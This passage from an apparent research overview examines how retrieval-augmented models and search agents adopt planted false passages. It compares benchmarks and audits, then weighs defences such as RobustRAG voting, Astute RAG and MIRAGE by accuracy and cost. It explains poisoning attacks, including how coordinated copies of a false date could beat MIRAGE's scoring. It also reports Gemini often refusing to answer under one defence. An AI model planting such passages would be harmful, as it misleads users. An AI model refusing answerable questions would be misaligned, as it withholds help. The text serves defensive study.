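The benchmarks also ensure that the agent encounters the falsehood. Shah and Ozgur put their false article at the top of the first search's results, and GPT-5.4 retrieved the false summary in every *DRNoise* run. A real search engine may omit such a page or rank it too low for the agent to see. The benchmarks therefore mainly measure how often an agent adopts a false claim it has seen, while the audits also reflect how often it sees one.

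Newer models may account for part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The newest model in Shah and Ozgur's test was GPT-5, whereas the NPR audit used the chatbot versions available in July 2026. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are much newer than GPT-5, failed most of the *DRNoise* tasks. All these scores may be a poor guide to models released since.

Companies can also correct individual answers after an audit. Microsoft's search engine no longer produces AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR shared with the company, and Google updated some of its responses. Repeating the same questions could therefore show an improvement that doesn't extend to other false claims. A tester who plans to repeat an audit should keep some questions unpublished and write new ones each time.

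None of these audits included a rerun of the question without the false page, so they can't establish what caused a particular wrong answer. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Those sources may have misled Claude, or they may have been more common for stories that few reliable outlets had covered. An operator can test whether false pages cause errors by inserting them into saved copies of real search results and running the agent with and without them, as Chen and colleagues did. This method keeps most of the realism of an audit, but it doesn't measure how often the false page would have appeared in a live search.

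## Defences and what they cost

An operator can try to stop a false passage before it enters the prompt, while the model compares it with other information, or after the model has written an answer. A defence at any of these points can also reject a true passage, and few published tests measure how often that happens.

### Screening passages for credibility

The screen that takes the least work is a rating of the website each passage comes from. MIRAGE, the defence for long answers by Eletter and colleagues, includes such ratings as a minor component. It gives Wikipedia 0.9, government and university sites 0.8, ordinary .com sites 0.5 and forums 0.2. Encyclopaedia Britannica gets 0.5 because its address ends in .com, and the travel blog that misdates the Sydney Harbour Bridge would probably get the same score.

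*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a finer screen that splits documents into short facts, such as (Sydney Harbour Bridge, opened in, 1923). A language model checks whether the two things named in each fact exist and whether the relation between them is right, then gives the fact a credibility score from 0 to 10. The system ranks facts by a weighted sum of this score and their similarity to the question, then links the highest-ranked ones into chains, because the test questions need facts from several documents.

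The test used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and added one false document per question. On HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B answered 49.9% of questions correctly without the false document and 19.3% with it. The table shows its accuracy with several defences, first when the researchers supplied perfect credibility scores and then when a model assigned them.

| Defence | Perfect scores | Scores from a model |
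|---|---|---|
| Delete low-scoring documents | 49.9% | 38.6% |
| CrAM (pay less attention to low-scoring documents) | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| ReliableRAG, answering from the selected facts | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| ReliableRAG, answering from the documents behind those facts | 55.1% | 32.3% |

Only the last column resembles real use, because an operator with perfect scores would already know which documents were false. In that column, the better version of ReliableRAG beats simple deletion by 1.7 points, although its lead on the other two datasets was 4 to 7 points. Simple deletion drops from 49.9% to 38.6% both because the screen let false documents through and because it removed true ones.

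The model that assigns the scores can judge claims about the bridge only from what it learned in training. If it learned that a minister holds an office and a new page correctly names a successor, it may well mark the page as false. Scoring facts this way is therefore close to comparing passages with parametric knowledge, even though the scoring happens before the question arrives.

### Comparing passages with the model's own answer

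In *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the model explicitly compares what it remembers with what was retrieved. It first writes a short passage from memory, or none if it has nothing reliable to add. It then receives this passage and the retrieved ones, each labelled by origin. It groups the passages that agree, discards irrelevant ones, proposes an answer for each group and picks the most reliable answer.

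In one example, the model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. Its own passage named Zachary Levi, and one retrieved passage seemed to support that answer, but four others named Jason Lee. The model assigned 95% confidence to Lee and 25% to Levi, and correctly answered Lee. The method can therefore correct the model's memory as well as protect it from misleading passages.

On about 1,000 questions, each paired with ten Google results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 54.5% correctly without the passages, 55.5% with ordinary retrieval and 61.7% with Astute RAG. Sampling several ordinary answers and choosing the most consistent one reached 58.7%, so about half of the gain didn't require comparing sources, though this method had roughly three times the token cost. Astute RAG needs two model calls instead of one, but the added cost was under 5%, presumably because the first call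 doesn't include the passages.

For 19.2% of the questions, Claude was right either with the retrieved passages or without them, but not both. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of these cases and the answer with passages in 52.6%, so always favouring one would do little better than chance. Astute RAG chose the correct answer about 80% of the time. However, the passages were ordinary search results, and many of the errors probably came from irrelevant pages rather than false ones.

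Astute RAG does much worse when false passages agree with each other. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) took 200 questions that each had two correct answers, with one document supporting each answer, and added one to three documents supporting a false answer. The performance of Astute RAG with Llama 3.3 70B fell by 46%, the same drop as with an ordinary prompt. Choosing the most reliable group can also leave out a valid answer. On a separate set of ambiguous questions, GPT-4o-mini gave all the right answers and no wrong ones 51.5% of the time with an ordinary prompt, but 15.0% with Astute RAG.

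### Answering from each passage separately

When a model reads ten passages together, one false passage can change how it uses the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that avoids this by having the model answer from each passage alone and then combining the answers. For some questions, RobustRAG has a mathematical guarantee of robustness.

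The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. Suppose ten passages produce seven votes for 1932 and three for 1923. If someone alters one of the seven to support 1923, the vote becomes 6 to 4 and 1932 still wins. Altering two makes it 5 to 5, a tie. Each altered passage takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The winner is therefore safe against m altered passages if

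votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2m

The lead here is 4, so the condition holds for m = 1 and fails for m = 2.

Planted pages work slightly differently, because each new page in the top ten pushes out the lowest-ranked one, whichever answer that page supported. The rule here is to drop the m lowest-ranked passages, count the remaining votes, and check that the lead is greater than m. If the two lowest-ranked pages both supported 1923, the remaining vote is 7 to 1 and two planted pages can't change the winner. If both supported 1932, the remaining vote is 5 to 3 and two planted pages can force a tie.

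The guarantee holds whatever the false passages contain, even if their author knows how the defence works. It assumes that at most m passages are false additions or alterations, that each passage gets one vote, including copies of the same page, that the program counts different wordings of the same answer together, and that the model always gives the same answer to the same passage. The guarantee covers whichever answer won the original vote, even if that answer is false. If seven of the ten pages had copied the blog's date, the vote would be 7 to 3 for 1923, and correcting one of them wouldn't change the result.

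Voting is also weak when only one passage holds the answer. Suppose an archive page gives the opening date as 1932 and the other nine pages are about ferries and hotels. The model replies "I don't know" nine times, and 1932 wins with a single vote. One page with a false date would then tie the vote, and two with the same false date would win it. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone if the false ones outnumbered the useful true ones.

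Free-form answers need an extra step, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different votes. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the frequent keywords, with the passages left out of the prompt. Another adds up the next-token probabilities the model computes for each passage separately, so no passage can add more than 1 to any token's total.

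The researchers tested the keyword version of RobustRAG on 100 questions about recent news, using Mistral 7B and ten Google results. Without false passages, it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. With one false passage, a correct answer was guaranteed for 38% of the questions. Under the PoisonedRAG attack with one planted passage, it answered 72% correctly, compared with 16% without the defence.

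The gap between 72% and 38% matters because the attack wasn't designed to beat RobustRAG. False text adapted to the defence could lower accuracy from 72%, but not below 38% on these questions while only one passage is false. Xiang and colleagues note that adapted attacks have disproved the claims made for many earlier defences. The tests of Astute RAG, ReliableRAG and MIRAGE didn't adapt the false text, and these methods have no guaranteed minimum accuracy, so their results are best read as performance against text written without knowledge of the defence.

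The guarantee shrinks as the number of false passages grows, and reaches zero when five of the ten are false. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval, rather than ten times, because each call reads only one passage. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later method that combines random groups of three passages, has a similarly mild default test, which plants false text in one of eight passages (20%, rounded down).

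Splitting up the passages can lower accuracy even when nobody has planted a false one, because a question may need one fact from each of two pages. Putting three passages in each group removed a 7-point loss of accuracy in one version of RobustRAG, but it also weakened the guarantee, since one false passage can spoil its whole group. Wang, Wan and colleagues tested RobustRAG on ordinary search results and found that it lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 53.7% to 45.6%. They report that Gemini often refused to answer.

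Voting also discards correct answers when a question has more than one. Someone who asks when Michael Jordan was born might mean the basketball player (1963) or the professor (1956), and a vote would drop one of them. MADAM-RAG, the system by Wang, Prasad and colleagues, assigns a copy of the model to each document and lets the copies revise their answers over up to three rounds. Another call summarises each round, so ten documents would take up to 33 model calls. On questions from FaithEval with conflicting documents, MADAM-RAG raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 27.3% to 43.1%. On a harder set that mixed ambiguity, false documents and irrelevant ones, accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 34.4%.

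### Long answers

A biography or an explanation contains dozens of claims, so there is no single answer to vote on. Eletter and colleagues designed MIRAGE, from July 2026, to compare the claims before the model writes anything. It treats each sentence in the retrieved passages as a claim. A small classifier then judges whether claims from different passages support or contradict each other, and a further search looks for evidence against the leading ones. Each claim gets a score:

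score = log(1 + number of supporting claims) + 0.5 × website rating + 0.3 × search score

MIRAGE removes claims to make the remaining set as well supported and consistent as it can. If this set passes a check for contradictions and comes from at least two websites, the model writes its answer using only those claims. Otherwise the model answers from memory, without using the passages.

The researchers tested MIRAGE on four datasets with 20 passages per question. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite either half or all of the passages to include errors, and scored the answers from 0 to 100 for factuality. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's average factuality score over the four datasets.

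| Method | Half the passages false | All passages false |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| Retrieval without a defence | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| RobustRAG | 49.8 | 29.2 |
| Astute RAG | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| MIRAGE | 83.4 | 78.0 |

RobustRAG did worse than having no defence, which suggests that its approach of combining short answers doesn't work well for long ones. MIRAGE was the only method that beat switching retrieval off. When every passage was false, it did this by blocking retrieval for every question. Eletter and colleagues attribute the remaining 2-point difference partly to the prompt MIRAGE uses after blocking, which tells the model not to speculate.

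The half-false column is better evidence that MIRAGE can separate true claims from false ones, but the test favours MIRAGE because the researchers rewrote each passage separately, so the errors mostly disagreed with one another. Suppose five .com sites reprint the same wrong date and one Wikipedia page has the right one. Each copy is supported by the other four and scores at least log 5 + 0.25, or 1.86, while the Wikipedia claim can't score more than 0.75. Unless the search for counter-evidence finds other pages with the right date, MIRAGE will probably delete the true date and keep the false one. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated falsehoods may look trustworthy.

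With clean passages, MIRAGE scored 87.6, compared with 85.3 for ordinary retrieval, even though it blocked retrieval for 12.8% of these questions. Blocking did little harm here because GPT-4o-mini could answer many of the questions from memory. It could not do that if the passages were a company's private files. MIRAGE takes little compute to run, with one call to the main model and up to 424 checks by the small classifier.

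### Training on conflicting passages

A developer can train the model on examples of conflict instead of filtering passages. Jiang and colleagues tested three such models. CAG learned to use credibility labels attached to documents, and Self-RAG learned to write short judgements about whether to search and whether a passage is relevant. Knowledgeable-R1 learned through reinforcement learning to use its own knowledge when the context is misleading.

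With one false document per HotpotQA question, Knowledgeable-R1 answered 26.8% of questions correctly, Self-RAG 18.3%, and CAG 5.8%, even though CAG was given perfect labels. The researchers attribute CAG's score partly to long-winded answers that failed the exact-match test. Simply deleting low-scoring documents did better than all three, at 38.6%. The three models started from different base models, and the comparison doesn't include those base models without the special training, so it can't show how much the training helped.

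Training adds no model calls once it is finished, but it sets the model's behaviour in advance. If every passage in the training set that conflicts with the model's memory is false, the model can learn to treat such a conflict as a sign that the passage is false. Training on Faithfulness-QA, the dataset of altered texts described earlier, uses very similar material to teach the model the opposite, to trust the passage over its memory.

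Li and colleagues make the same adjustment without training. Their method, JuICE, uses four examples to find attention heads that reliably push the model towards its memory or towards the passage. It then takes two runs per question instead of one. The first run records what those heads produce, and the second adds scaled copies of that output. The same model can therefore serve operators who worry about misleading text and operators who need to correct outdated memory. But the operator has to choose the direction, because JuICE doesn't detect which source is right.

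### Checking the finished answer

A final check has to use something other than the retrieved passages, or it will miss any falsehood copied from them. Eletter and colleagues tried using the model's memory. They generated one answer from a mixture of clean and false passages and another with no passages, then kept only the claims in the first answer that the second supported.

On the FAVA dataset, this check raised GPT-4o-mini's factuality score from 63.9 to 68.2 but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 69.0 to 64.7. GPT-4o-mini's answer without passages would have scored 81.2. The check also removes any true claim that the model could get only from the passages, which defeats the purpose of retrieval. It requires two full answers, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of claims.

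### The price of distrust

A model that relies less on retrieved passages will repeat fewer falsehoods, but it will also reject more true passages that update its memory. In the invented example below, a model answers 200 questions, each with one passage that contradicts its memory. In 100 cases the passage is a true update, and in the other 100 it is false and the model's memory is right. When the model rejects a passage, it gives its remembered answer.

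| | High trust in passages | Low trust in passages |
|---|---|---|
| True updates accepted | 95 | 60 |
| True updates rejected | 5 | 40 |
| False passages accepted | 80 | 25 |
| False passages rejected | 20 | 75 |
| Correct answers out of 200 | 115 | 135 |

Low trust cut errors on the false passages from 80% to 25%, but it raised rejected updates from 5% to 40%. A test that included only the false passages would measure the drop in errors but not the rise in rejected updates.

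Low trust gives more correct answers here only because false passages are as common as updates. With 1,000 true updates and 100 false passages, high trust would give 970 correct answers and low trust 675. Moving from high to low trust loses 35 correct answers per 100 updates and gains 55 per 100 false passages, so it helps only if there are more than 7 false passages for every 11 updates. As a model ages, more of what it learned goes out of date, which shifts the balance towards high trust.

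Raising or lowering trust in retrieved passages only exchanges one error for the other. A defence that can tell the two kinds of passage apart might accept 90 of the updates and only 25 of the false passages. To check this, a tester needs both the share of false passages that the system follows and the share of true corrections that it rejects, which overall accuracy doesn't separate. Astute RAG's 80% success rate on conflicts could mean that it accepted every correct passage and followed 42% of the wrong ones, or that it resisted every wrong passage and rejected 38% of the right ones. An operator worried about planted pages would want the second system, and an operator of a news service would want the first.

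A tester also needs the abstention rate for each kind of passage and the number of model calls. The number of calls matters because an operator could spend the same money on sampling several ordinary answers, which gave about half of Astute RAG's gain. The tester needs to run the same tests on defences that only change the prompt, such as asking a model for both its own answer and the passage's, or telling a search agent to verify its answer.
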